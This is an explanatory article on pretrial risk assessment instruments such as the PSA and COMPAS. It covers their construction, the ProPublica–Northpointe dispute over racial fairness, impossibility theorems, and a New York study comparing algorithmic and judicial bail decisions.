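# Pretrial risk assessment: how fairness measured in an algorithm was lost in the courtroom

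## How bail is decided and where a risk score enters

Pretrial risk assessment means estimating, from a defendant's record, how likely that person is to miss court or be arrested again while free before trial. Many American courts do this with a risk assessment instrument, a formula that turns facts such as age and criminal history into a score. The two best known are the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and COMPAS. Researchers can test whether a score is accurate and whether it treats racial groups evenly, and some scores do well on those tests. Judges can still follow, reinterpret or ignore the score, so a court can treat people unequally even when it uses a score that passed.

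### From arrest to outcome

In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting and book him into the county jail. He has one misdemeanor conviction, another charge pending and one missed court date from last year. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a study of the PSA in Multnomah County, Oregon, reports that Americans go through more than ten million jail bookings a year and that a first court appearance usually follows within 24 to 36 hours. The PSA requires no interview. In Multnomah County, jail-based staff look up the defendant's record in state and local databases, compute the scores and write a report for the judge.

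Bail hearings are short. *Requiring Written Bail Determinations* (Smith 2026) recounts a federal court's 2017 findings about Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Up to 45 people appeared by video, one after another, for one to two minutes each. They almost never had a lawyer and were often told not to speak. Hearing officers mostly applied a schedule that fixed bail by offence. In 2015 they went below it in 7.2 percent of cases and above it in 10.7 percent. Harris County's hearings were especially short. *Some Observations Pretrial Hearings Before and After the PFA* reports that observers in four Illinois counties timed most hearings at four to six minutes before the state's bail reform. Afterwards the median was four to seven minutes, though detention hearings grew longer.

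In those minutes the judge (in some counties a magistrate, commissioner or hearing officer) has a few options. Non-financial release, which Wisconsin calls a signature bond, lets the man go home without paying, perhaps on condition that he checks in with a supervising agency. With cash bail, he is released only if money is deposited with the court. Where the law allows, the judge can also order detention outright.

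Cash bail often results in detention, since a judge who sets it makes release depend on whether the defendant can pay. Smith cites figures from Philadelphia, where 40 percent of defendants with bail set at $500 stayed in jail, and from Houston, where more than half of misdemeanor defendants did, with bail averaging $2,786. Detention is also likely to hurt the defendant's case. Paul Heaton, Sandra Mayson and Megan Stevenson, whom Smith also cites, estimated that it makes a guilty plea 25 percent more likely for reasons unrelated to guilt.

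If he is released, a failure to appear or a new criminal arrest can enter his record. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, a project that helps courts adopt the instrument, defines a failure to appear as a missed hearing to which the court responds with a warrant or something similar. A new criminal arrest is any arrest during release, including one by citation or summons. Both depend on officials as well as on the defendant, because the data won't show a failure to appear if the judge lets a missed hearing pass, or an arrest if police never discover the offence. If he stays in jail, nobody learns how he would have behaved on release, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

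### Why courts took up scores

Reformers mainly wanted to stop courts from basing pretrial release on how much money a person had. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, developed the PSA in 2013 partly for this reason, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021). Reformers also hoped to make decisions more consistent. Lovins and Magnuson note that judges differ widely in how they weigh the same facts, so people with similar records get different terms of release in the same courthouse.

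Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) also argue, in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, that a judge with only a few minutes per case will estimate risk anyway, and that a formula with published weights does so more accurately and more openly than someone skimming a file. They were responding to the Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group that had once promoted the instruments but called for their abolition in 2020. The group described them as "a veneer of scientific objectivity" over weak guesses drawn from an unequal system.

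Adoption continued after that reversal. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists four states that use the instrument statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 counties and cities elsewhere, ranging in size from Los Angeles County to Harding County, New Mexico, population 657. Nineteen of the local entries date from 2025 or 2026, thirteen of them in New Mexico. The list gives only starting years, so it may include courts that have since dropped the PSA, but it also covers only one instrument. It includes eight North Carolina counties, while eighteen reported using some risk assessment in the 2023 survey that preceded UNC Criminal Justice Innovation Lab's *Pretrial Risk Assessments in North Carolina*. A presentation on Hawaii's bail law, *2026 Criminal Justice and Civil Liberties* (2026), counts 23 states besides Hawaii that use pretrial risk assessment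 and only three that have eliminated cash bail.

### How the Public Safety Assessment is built

Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp created the PSA under contract to the Arnold foundation. *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* describes the nine datasets they used, which came from seven states and the federal courts and contained 1,515,051 cases and 960 candidate factors. They narrowed the cases to the 746,525 in which the defendant was released at some point before trial. The weights therefore reflect defendants whom earlier judges chose to release or who could pay bail.

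Nine factors survived:

- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- a charge already pending at the time of arrest
- a prior misdemeanor conviction
- a prior felony conviction
- a prior violent conviction
- a failure to appear in the past two years
- an older failure to appear
- a prior sentence to incarceration

The factors do not include race, employment or housing. The developers also tested information that staff can get only by interviewing the defendant, and found that it did not improve prediction, according to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019).

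The weights come from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. It models the logarithm of the odds as a weighted sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of, say, a new arrest, and each x is a factor. Raising e to the power of a factor's weight b gives its odds ratio, the number by which the odds are multiplied when the factor is present. Lowenkamp told Stanford Law School that the developers rounded these odds ratios to make scoring easier and to help the instrument work in new places. The regression multiplies odds ratios while the scoring table adds points, so the total can rank people and is not itself a probability. To find the probability for a given score, one has to count how many people with that score missed court or had a new arrest.

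The points in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give the following result for the man arrested for shoplifting.

| Fact | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 | not used |
| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One failure to appear in past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
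| Total points | 4 of 7 | 7 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
| Result in the report | score 4 | score 5 | no flag |

The first two totals convert to separate scales from 1 to 6. The third triggers a violence flag at four points or more. In the development data, 31 percent of people with a failure-to-appear score of 4 missed court, and 48 percent of people with a new-arrest score of 5 had a new arrest. If the man had been 23 with the same record, his new-arrest total would have been two points lower, giving him a score of 4 instead of 5. The observed rate at that score was 30 percent. His failure-to-appear score would have been the same because it doesn't include age.

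The violence flag is the least reliable of the three results. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research reported that, in the development data, the rate of new violent arrests was 1 to 3 percent for people without the flag and 4 to 11 percent for people with it, so 89 to 96 percent of flagged people had no such arrest. Multnomah County calculates the flag but leaves it out of the report to judges for fear of misinforming them.

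### From score to recommendation

The man's scores of 4 and 5 are predictions and don't specify what the judge should do with him. Local officials therefore write a second document, called a decision-making framework in some places and a release conditions matrix in others, that pairs each combination of scores with a recommendation, such as release without cash bail. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The framework there combined the scores with state law, local resources and the community's policies and values to produce a non-binding recommendation on bail and supervision.

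Other counties use the scores differently. Multnomah County's matrix sets only how closely defendants are monitored, from no monitoring to a weekly phone call with perhaps one visit a month, and judges there do not use the scores to decide between release and detention. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research advises that a matrix should never include detention or financial conditions. But in a survey by the Pretrial Justice Institute, two out of three counties reported using an instrument, and of those, half used it to set money bond and nearly three in four used it to decide whether to release or detain. The same pair of scores can lead to a phone call in one county and cash bail in the next. A test of the score would not detect this difference, because the predictions could be equally accurate in both counties.

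Outsiders can see where the PSA's prediction ends and policy begins, because its factors and points are public. COMPAS is a commercial product with many more inputs. Its owner, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), will not share the factors, weights or scaling, a complaint repeated in *Pretrial Assessments* by NAPSA, the association of pretrial services agencies. The undisclosed formula is probably not very sophisticated. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the field, reports that researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS found something close to a simple weighted sum. The public dispute over racial bias in risk scores began when *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) examined the use of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida.

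### Five links

The route from a defendant's record to what finally happens has five links: data, score, recommendation, judge's decision and outcome. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a compact notation for most of it. Let X stand for the recorded facts and Y for the outcome. The instrument's prediction is a function of the recorded facts alone:

Ŷ_M = f(X)

The judge forms a prediction too, from more material:

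Ŷ_H = g(X, U, ε)

U is information available to the judge but not to the formula, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. The last term, ε, is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or a defendant's manner when it has little to do with risk. The decision, D, can depend on the two predictions and on aims such as deterrence, which are not predictions.

This separates three questions that public argument tends to treat as one: how close Ŷ_M comes to Y, whether it comes closer than Ŷ_H does, and how D changes once the judge has seen Ŷ_M. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that answering one does not settle the others, since even a highly accurate score will have little effect if judges routinely disregard it. An override is a judge's departure from the recommendation, towards either leniency or severity. It may be wise, if the judge has noticed something in U that matters, or it may be a product of ε, and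 the court file will often look the same in either case.

An algorithm-level guarantee is a claim about accuracy or fairness that rests on testing f alone. Lovins and Magnuson make such a claim, and they are unusually clear that their validation evaluates the tool, not the system's responses to it. They write that a separate analysis would have to determine whether the county's monitoring decisions were appropriate or did any good.

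### Measuring a score

Researchers mostly report a risk score's accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The share of correct predictions is a poor measure because, if fewer than 5 percent of people reoffend, a formula that predicts nobody will is right more than 95 percent of the time.

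Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, reviewed eleven studies of six pretrial instruments and found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73. Individual courts can fall below that range. For failure to appear, the AUC was 0.633 in Multnomah County and 0.55 in Harris County, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Even an instrument with a respectable AUC makes many errors. In Multnomah County, 14.5 percent of the people in the lowest-risk group for failure to appear missed court, compared with 43.2 percent in the highest, so most people in the highest group did not miss court.

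Two other measures matter more for fairness. A score is calibrated when people with the same score have the same observed rate of the predicted outcome, whatever their group. The false positive rate is the share flagged as high risk among people who would not have that outcome. A score can do well on calibration and still do poorly on false positive rates.

*Beyond the Algorithm*, by Picard, Watkins and colleagues, showed this with an instrument built purely for research and applied to some 175,000 people arrested in New York City in 2015. Its AUC was 0.719 for Black defendants, 0.735 for Hispanic defendants and 0.724 for white defendants. In the top risk category, between 70 and 72 percent of each group had a new arrest within two years. Calibration was less even in the "moderate" category, where the rates were 39 percent for Black defendants, 33 percent for Hispanic defendants and 26 percent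 for white defendants. The researchers then counted the top two categories as high risk. Among people with no new arrest, the instrument had classified 23 percent of Black defendants, 17 percent of Hispanic defendants and 10 percent of white defendants as high risk.

Much of the gap follows from the overall rearrest rates, which were 43, 34 and 26 percent. If a group has more rearrests, for whatever reason, including heavier policing, more of its members will fall into the high categories, including some who will never be rearrested. No court used the instrument, but if judges had detained everyone in the high-risk class and no one else, they would have jailed 37 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Picard and colleagues favoured keeping the formula and changing the recommendation. Their simulation suggested that if courts reserved detention for people who both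 faced a violent charge and fell into the higher risk categories, fewer people would go to jail and the racial gap could narrow.

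## Broward County, Florida: the dispute over whether COMPAS scores are fair

Picard and colleagues modelled their New York simulation on an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a score that a court in Broward County, Florida, was using. In *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, Angwin and colleagues argued that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, now Equivant, denied it. Both sides used the same county data, and their main figures do not contradict each other, but they disagreed about which figures show whether a score is fair.

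### ProPublica's count

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which accompanied the story, explains that reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the scores of the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because Broward used COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release or detain people at that stage. The scores drew on 137 questions, and ProPublica said the answers came either from defendants or from criminal records. Each defendant received separate scores from 1 to 10 for general recidivism, violence and failure to appear. Northpointe labelled 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

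The reporters matched scores to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75 percent of a random sample of 400. They defined recidivism as an arrest for a new offence within two years of the assessment, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. To compare racial groups, they took the 7,214 people with two years of follow-up and treated anyone with a medium or high score as flagged. They chose this cut-off because Northpointe's guide for practitioners said that supervising agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones.

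| General recidivism score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Had a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Had a medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| Flagged, among people with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among people with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Had a new arrest, among flagged people | 63% | 59% |

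ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely to have had a low score. The gap remained when the reporters counted only high scores as flags, with Black defendants who had no new arrest three times as likely as their white counterparts to have been flagged. The violence score had a similar gap, with false positive rates of 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants, and only 20 percent of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent offence.

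Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the same data to test whether longer criminal records fully explained the gap. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

### Northpointe's reply

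Northpointe rejected the findings in the original story and later published a longer reply by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. They looked at how many of the defendants flagged by COMPAS were later arrested again. At ProPublica's cut-off, 63 percent of flagged Black defendants and 59 percent of flagged white defendants were (last row of the table). A flag therefore meant roughly the same risk in both groups, a property called predictive parity. The small difference suggests, if anything, that the flag was slightly too harsh on white defendants.

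In a separate rejoinder, Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp, who had helped create the PSA, checked calibration rather than predictive parity. Predictive parity pools everyone above a cut-off, so a calibrated score can fail it if the flagged members of one group mostly score 5 or 6 and those of the other mostly score 9 or 10. Chouldechova confirmed that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race and had predictive parity at the cut-offs that mattered.

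COMPAS was not calibrated by sex, though. ProPublica estimated that 47.5 percent of women with a high score had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men. A Broward judge who took a high score at face value would have overestimated the risk for women. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

Each side had a good reason for its choice. A judge needs a score of 7 to mean the same thing for every defendant. If the scores were not calibrated, the judge would have an incentive to interpret them differently by race. A defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

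### Why the two measures conflict

A little algebra shows that the two sides' figures depend on each other. Take a group of N people and call its base rate p, the share who will have a new arrest. Let FNR be the false negative rate, the share of those people whom the score fails to flag. The number of correct flags, or true positives, is then

TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who will have a new arrest. This is what Northpointe compared. If FP is the number of false positives, then PPV = TP / (TP + FP), which rearranges to

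FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate, FPR, divides FP by the (1 − p)N people who will have no new arrest. Substituting for TP makes N cancel:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity holds for any procedure that sorts people into two classes, whether by a formula or a judge's decision. If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

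Suppose a score is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 60 percent of the people it flags will have a new arrest (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 40 percent of the people who will have one (an FNR of 0.4). In the first group, the base rate is 50 percent, so 500 people will have a new arrest and the score flags 300 of them. For PPV to be 0.6, it must also flag 200 of the 500 who will not, a false positive rate of 40 percent. In the second group, the base rate is 30 percent, so the score flags 180 of the 300 people who will have a new arrest and 120 of the 700 who will not, a false positive rate of about 17 percent. Nobody has treated the groups differently, but a person who will not have a new arrest is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

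In Broward, the base rates of rearrest were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been 27 percent. The actual rate was 23 percent, compared with 45 percent for Black defendants. On this calculation, most of the gap comes from the difference in base rates. The rest comes mainly from the fact that, among defendants who were later arrested, COMPAS had rated a larger share of white defendants than Black defendants as low risk.

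The identity also helps show the effect of an error discovered later. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the way ProPublica built its two-year sample had inflated the recidivism rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error barely affected the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding survives, but it did inflate PPV. With the error rates unchanged, the lower base rate implies that about 52 percent of flagged people had a new arrest, not the 61 percent in ProPublica's table for all defendants. The correction therefore makes a flag look less informative than either side had assumed.

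### What the theorems rule out

Chouldechova concluded from the identity that when base rates differ between groups, a score with predictive parity at a given cut-off cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates there, unless it never flags anyone wrongly. This holds however the score was built, so Northpointe could not have changed COMPAS to satisfy both sides while the base rates differed.

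COMPAS could have given up one fairness property to gain another. Chouldechova calculated the effect of lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants while holding positive predictive value (PPV) at 0.591, its value for white defendants. COMPAS would have had to miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, rather than the 28 percent it actually missed. She thought it might sometimes be better to let PPV differ between the groups. Even a small difference allows a wide range of error rates, and one way to do this is to use a different cut-off for each group.

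Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that needs no cut-off. They considered scores that state a probability and set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30 percent have the predicted outcome.
- Balance for the negative class: people who will not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
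- Balance for the positive class: people who will have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the two groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect. The reason fits in a few lines. Calibration forces the average score in a group to equal its base rate p. Let a be the average score of people who will have the outcome and b the average score of people who will not. Then

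p = pa + (1 − p)b, and so p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a)

The balance conditions require a and b to be the same in both groups. The right-hand side is then the same for both, so p must be too. The only exception is a = 1 and b = 0, where the score predicts perfectly and the second equation no longer applies.

Real scores meet such conditions only approximately, but Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Pretrial instruments, with AUC values around 0.7, are far from perfect predictors. The theorem also applies to human judgement, so replacing COMPAS with judges' own estimates of risk would not have removed the conflict.

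None of this proves that COMPAS was fair. The theorems show that some gap in error rates was unavoidable once COMPAS had predictive parity and the base rates differed, but they do not show that the gap had to be this large or that the inputs were the right ones. *Predictive Power at What Cost?* (Jabri, 2019) used Broward data from 2013 to 2016 to study the effect of adding information about defendants' neighbourhoods to a recidivism tool. The information barely improved prediction but substantially widened the gaps in false positive rates by race and by economic status, so a developer could leave it out with almost no loss of accuracy.

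### Whether arrests measure crime

Both sides counted a new arrest as a new offence, and so did people who applied the two theorems to Broward. To show how many offences this misses, Chouldechova cited FBI figures that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. Some people whom ProPublica counted as false positives had probably reoffended without getting caught.

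Rearrest records distort the comparison more when police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, cite ample evidence that they do, especially for drug and traffic offences, where arrests depend on where police look. Suppose that 40 percent of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The records will show base rates of 30 and 20 percent. A score calibrated to those records will on average rate the first group as 50 percent riskier than the second, even though both reoffend at the same rate. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) shows formally that a model that looks fair as a predictor of rearrest can be unfair as a predictor of reoffending. Since nobody can observe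 the missing offences, the paper proposes a sensitivity analysis to test how fairness findings would change under different assumptions about them, and applies it to COMPAS.

Defenders of the scores reply that researchers can look at violent crime alone, where police have much less discretion over whether to make an arrest. They also note that the racial make-up of violent offenders described by victims roughly matches that of the people arrested. Fogliato and colleagues tested this argument on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. More than three-quarters were simple assaults.

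For murder and rape, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates within a state. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders at higher rates. Much of this difference was geographical, because arrest rates were lower in places where a larger share of offenders were Black. The researchers suggest that police put fewer resources into less serious violence against Black victims, or that communities with a history of over-policing cooperate less with investigations. When they used regression to try to isolate the effect of race, the size and even the direction of the estimate depended on which crimes they included.

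These findings weaken the simplest form of the objection, which assumes that arrest records always exaggerate offending by Black people. They also weaken the defence, because they show that arrest is an uneven measure even of violence. They don't settle the dispute over Broward, because Florida was not among the 16 states, the data exclude unreported crimes, and the general recidivism score covers offences of every kind. Arrests for drugs may overstate the difference between the groups while arrests for assault understate it, and nobody knows the net effect.

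### Which standard, and at what cost

The mathematics doesn't determine which kind of fairness a court should want, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly declined to recommend one. In *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched American constitutional provisions, statutes, regulations and court rulings for equivalents of the technical fairness criteria. They link due process to procedural fairness, which concerns the inputs a tool may use, and equal protection to both fairness between groups and individual fairness, the idea that similar people should get similar results.

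In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that disproportionate impact on one race is "not irrelevant" but is not the sole test of unconstitutional discrimination. The unequal false positive rates that ProPublica measured could therefore support a challenge to a score, but would probably not win it alone. Equalising the rates with a separate cut-off for each race would mean that two people with the same score got different labels because of their race. That is hard to reconcile with the Court's 1920 statement that the law should treat "all persons similarly situated" alike.

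Nguyen and colleagues found that rules specific to risk tools often address inputs and group fairness, and that California has detailed legislation on group fairness. They found little that enforces individual fairness. Even rules about inputs are hard to enforce when the formula is secret. In *Flores v. Stanford*, a federal case in New York, COMPAS's owners imposed strict confidentiality limits on the expert who examined the tool.

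If a court detains the people with the highest predicted risk, it prevents the most new arrests it can for a given number of detentions. To equalise error rates, it would have to detain some people with lower scores and release some with higher ones, so the expected number of new arrests would rise. Many writers therefore describe a trade-off between fairness and public safety.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) dispute this in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. They used causal methods to separate bias already in the COMPAS data from bias added by the model, and concluded that models like COMPAS make the existing bias worse. They then imposed standard fairness constraints. They argue that a constrained model may predict rearrest less accurately without predicting crime less accurately, because rearrest is a biased measure of crime.

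The point about measurement is sound, and anyone who estimates how many more rearrests equal error rates would lead to should take account of it. But it doesn't show that equal error rates would lead to no more crime. Showing that would require knowing who reoffended without being arrested, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai themselves say that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. They also write that they know of no empirical evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. That is hard to reconcile with the victims' reports that Fogliato and colleagues describe, at least for violent crime. The effect of equal error rates on crime is better described as unknown, though it may well be small for some changes, such as dropping the neighbourhood data that Jabri studied.

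### What judges did with the scores

Both sides compared COMPAS scores with later arrests. Neither measured whom judges released, how much bail they set or how long anyone stayed in jail. Picard and colleagues say ProPublica used a series of examples to illustrate the harm to Black defendants, and concluded that COMPAS had led to racial bias in pretrial decisions. The examples make harm plausible but cannot show how often a high score changed a decision. Later writers have sometimes overlooked this limit. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, for example, say ProPublica showed that COMPAS more often gives Black people longer probation or prison time, but ProPublica's statistical analysis did not examine sentence lengths.

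A false positive rate for scores equals a rate of wrongful detention only if judges detain everyone with a flag and release everyone else. Chouldechova made this dependence explicit with a hypothetical rule that gives flagged people a heavier penalty and everyone else a lighter one. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups is then

Δ = (t_max − t_min) × (FPR_b − FPR_w)

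where t_max and t_min are the two penalties and the subscripts stand for Black and white defendants. If a flag meant 30 extra days in jail, Broward's error rates would cost Black defendants with no new arrest about six more days on average than white ones. If judges ignored the flag, the penalty would not vary with it and Δ would be zero, although the score's error rates would be exactly the same. Real judges do something in between, and every override moves the error rates of the decisions away from those of the score. Chouldechova warned that an instrument which meets a given fairness criterion may still have unequal effects "depending on how and where it is used".

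*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) observes that most research on the fairness of risk models assumes automated decisions made at a fixed threshold. Among the standard fairness measures, calibration by group is the notable exception because it is a property of the score itself, regardless of how anyone uses it. For the same reason, it gives no information about what a judge will do with the score.

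The ideal study would compare how judges treated similar defendants on either side of a COMPAS threshold, such as the one between 4 (low) and 5 (medium). *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* cites Cowgill (2018), which examined judges' use of COMPAS in Broward, for the finding that judges sometimes use the scores in bail decisions, and that "longer bailtime exerts a causal influence on defendants' outcomes, including recidivism". This complicates even the narrow argument about accuracy. If a high score lengthens a defendant's time in custody, and that time affects whether the defendant reoffends, then the later arrest is partly a result of the score and can't serve as an independent test of it.

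*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* also questions whether the dispute was about the right score. It notes that ProPublica did not analyse the failure-to-appear score, which may be the one intended for pretrial decisions. The general recidivism score predicts arrests over two years, whether or not the defendant's case is still open.

Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, in *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, studied decisions in Broward, though at sentencing rather than bail. They assembled more than ten thousand court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS and modelled the decision to order confinement. They estimated that people with low scores were much less likely to be sentenced to confinement than similar people in the earlier period, and people with high scores much more likely. Confinement fell for both Black and white defendants because many people had low scores, but the gap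 between the two groups widened because Black defendants had higher scores. A comparison of two periods can't rule out that something else changed in the courts at the same time. Neither ProPublica's error rates nor Northpointe's predictive parity could have revealed the drop in confinement, because the drop depended on how harshly judges had sentenced people before COMPAS.

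## New York City: the gains predicted if an algorithm decided instead of judges

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who had helped prove one of the two impossibility theorems, worked with three other researchers to compare an algorithm's predictions with judges' decisions in New York City. Neither side in the Broward dispute had asked whether COMPAS predicted better than the judges who used it. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimated that if an algorithm had chosen whom to detain, the city could have had up to 24.7 percent less crime with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court. The study is probably the strongest case for letting an algorithm decide on its own, but the courts that adopted risk scores left the decisions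 to judges.

### The cases and the model

The data cover arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. Of 1,460,462 cases, 758,027 required a judge to decide on release. In most of the others, police issued a ticket or the court resolved the case at the first hearing.

New York suited the comparison because, under state law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court. Most states also let judges consider the risk of new crimes, so a judge in those states who detains someone with a low risk of missing court may be worried about new crimes instead. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) report in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* that the judge typically had the charge, the criminal record and a release recommendation that a local nonprofit produced from a six-item checklist.

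Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict failure to appear from the current charge, the defendant's record and age. They left out race and sex. The model used gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed court before, and gives everyone who ends up in the same place the same prediction. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence and fits each new one to the errors that remain:

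F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + ν h_m(x)

F_m is the model after m trees, h_m is the newest tree, and ν is a small number that limits how much each tree can change the result. The PSA adds the same points for a pending charge for every defendant, while boosted trees can give the charge more weight for some defendants than for others if the data support it.

Even a flexible algorithm does not make missed court dates easy to predict. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (2024), Rambachan and Ludwig combined two other methods on the same city's records and reached an AUC of 0.69, within the range that Desmarais and colleagues found for ordinary pretrial instruments. If an algorithm could greatly improve on the judges' decisions, it was because those decisions left a lot of room for improvement.

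### Outcomes nobody observed

Judges had detained some of the people the algorithm would have released, so the researchers had no outcomes for them. This selective labels problem is more serious than an ordinary gap in the data because judges base their detention decisions partly on information missing from the data.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of Harris County, gives examples of information that judges used but the county's data did not show. Two cases with similar recorded features could end differently because one assault was much more severe. One judge granted a personal bond partly because the defendant had been in custody in another jurisdiction.

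Suppose a strict judge sees 100 defendants with identical records, releases 60 who seem reliable and detains the other 40. Nine of the 60 miss court, a rate of 15 percent. A model trained on these cases will predict 15 percent for all 100. If the judge was right that the other 40 were less reliable, a court that relies on that prediction to release them will see many more missed dates than it expects. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018), which also examines bail, warns that estimates that ignore information only the judge had "may be badly biased".

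Lenient judges help to fill the gap. In New York, which judge hears a case depends largely on who is on duty in that courtroom. Within the same courtroom and shift, assignment is close to random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge sees another 100 people with the same record and releases 90 of them, and 18 miss court. If all ten detainees would have appeared, the group's total would be 18, and if none would have, it would be 28. The strict judge's 100 defendants should have about the same total. Nine of the 60 that judge released missed court, so between 9 and 19 of the 40 detainees would have too. That is 22.5 to 47.5 percent, compared with 15 percent of those released, so in this example the strict judge did know something that wasn't in the record. Arnold and colleagues describe the ideal version of the method, a "supremely lenient" judge who releases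 nearly everyone and so reveals the risk of the whole group.

Kleinberg and colleagues used the same variation to test their algorithm. They began with the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released, since the outcomes were known for all of them. The algorithm then "detained" the riskiest until its release rate matched that of stricter judges. In the example, it would detain 30 of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, and the researchers would count how many of the remaining 60 missed court. Fewer defendants missed court under the strictest judges than under the most lenient ones, but the algorithm could have matched that reduction with about half as many extra detentions.

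This comparison never requires guessing what someone detained by a lenient judge would have done if released, but it assumes that lenient and strict judges are about equally good at using information outside the record. If lenient judges were better at it, the people they released would be unusually safe, and the comparison would overstate the algorithm's performance.

### The simulated gains

The headline figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm ranked all defendants by predicted risk and released them, lowest risk first, until it reached a chosen release rate. Some of these defendants had actually been jailed, so the researchers assumed they would have behaved like released defendants with similar recorded features. When the researchers instead assumed that the jailed defendants were riskier than this, the gains shrank but persisted across a wide range of assumptions.

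New York City judges released about 74 percent of defendants, and about 15 percent of those released missed court. The table below applies the two main results to 1,000 defendants.

| Policy | Detained | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 264 | 112 |
| Algorithm, same number detained | 264 | 84 |
| Algorithm, same number of missed court dates | 153 | 112 |

The city could have had either improvement, or some of each, but not both in full. Kleinberg and colleagues also found reductions in other categories of crime, including violent crime, even though they had trained the model only to predict failure to appear. This makes it less likely that judges were accepting more missed court dates to prevent violence.

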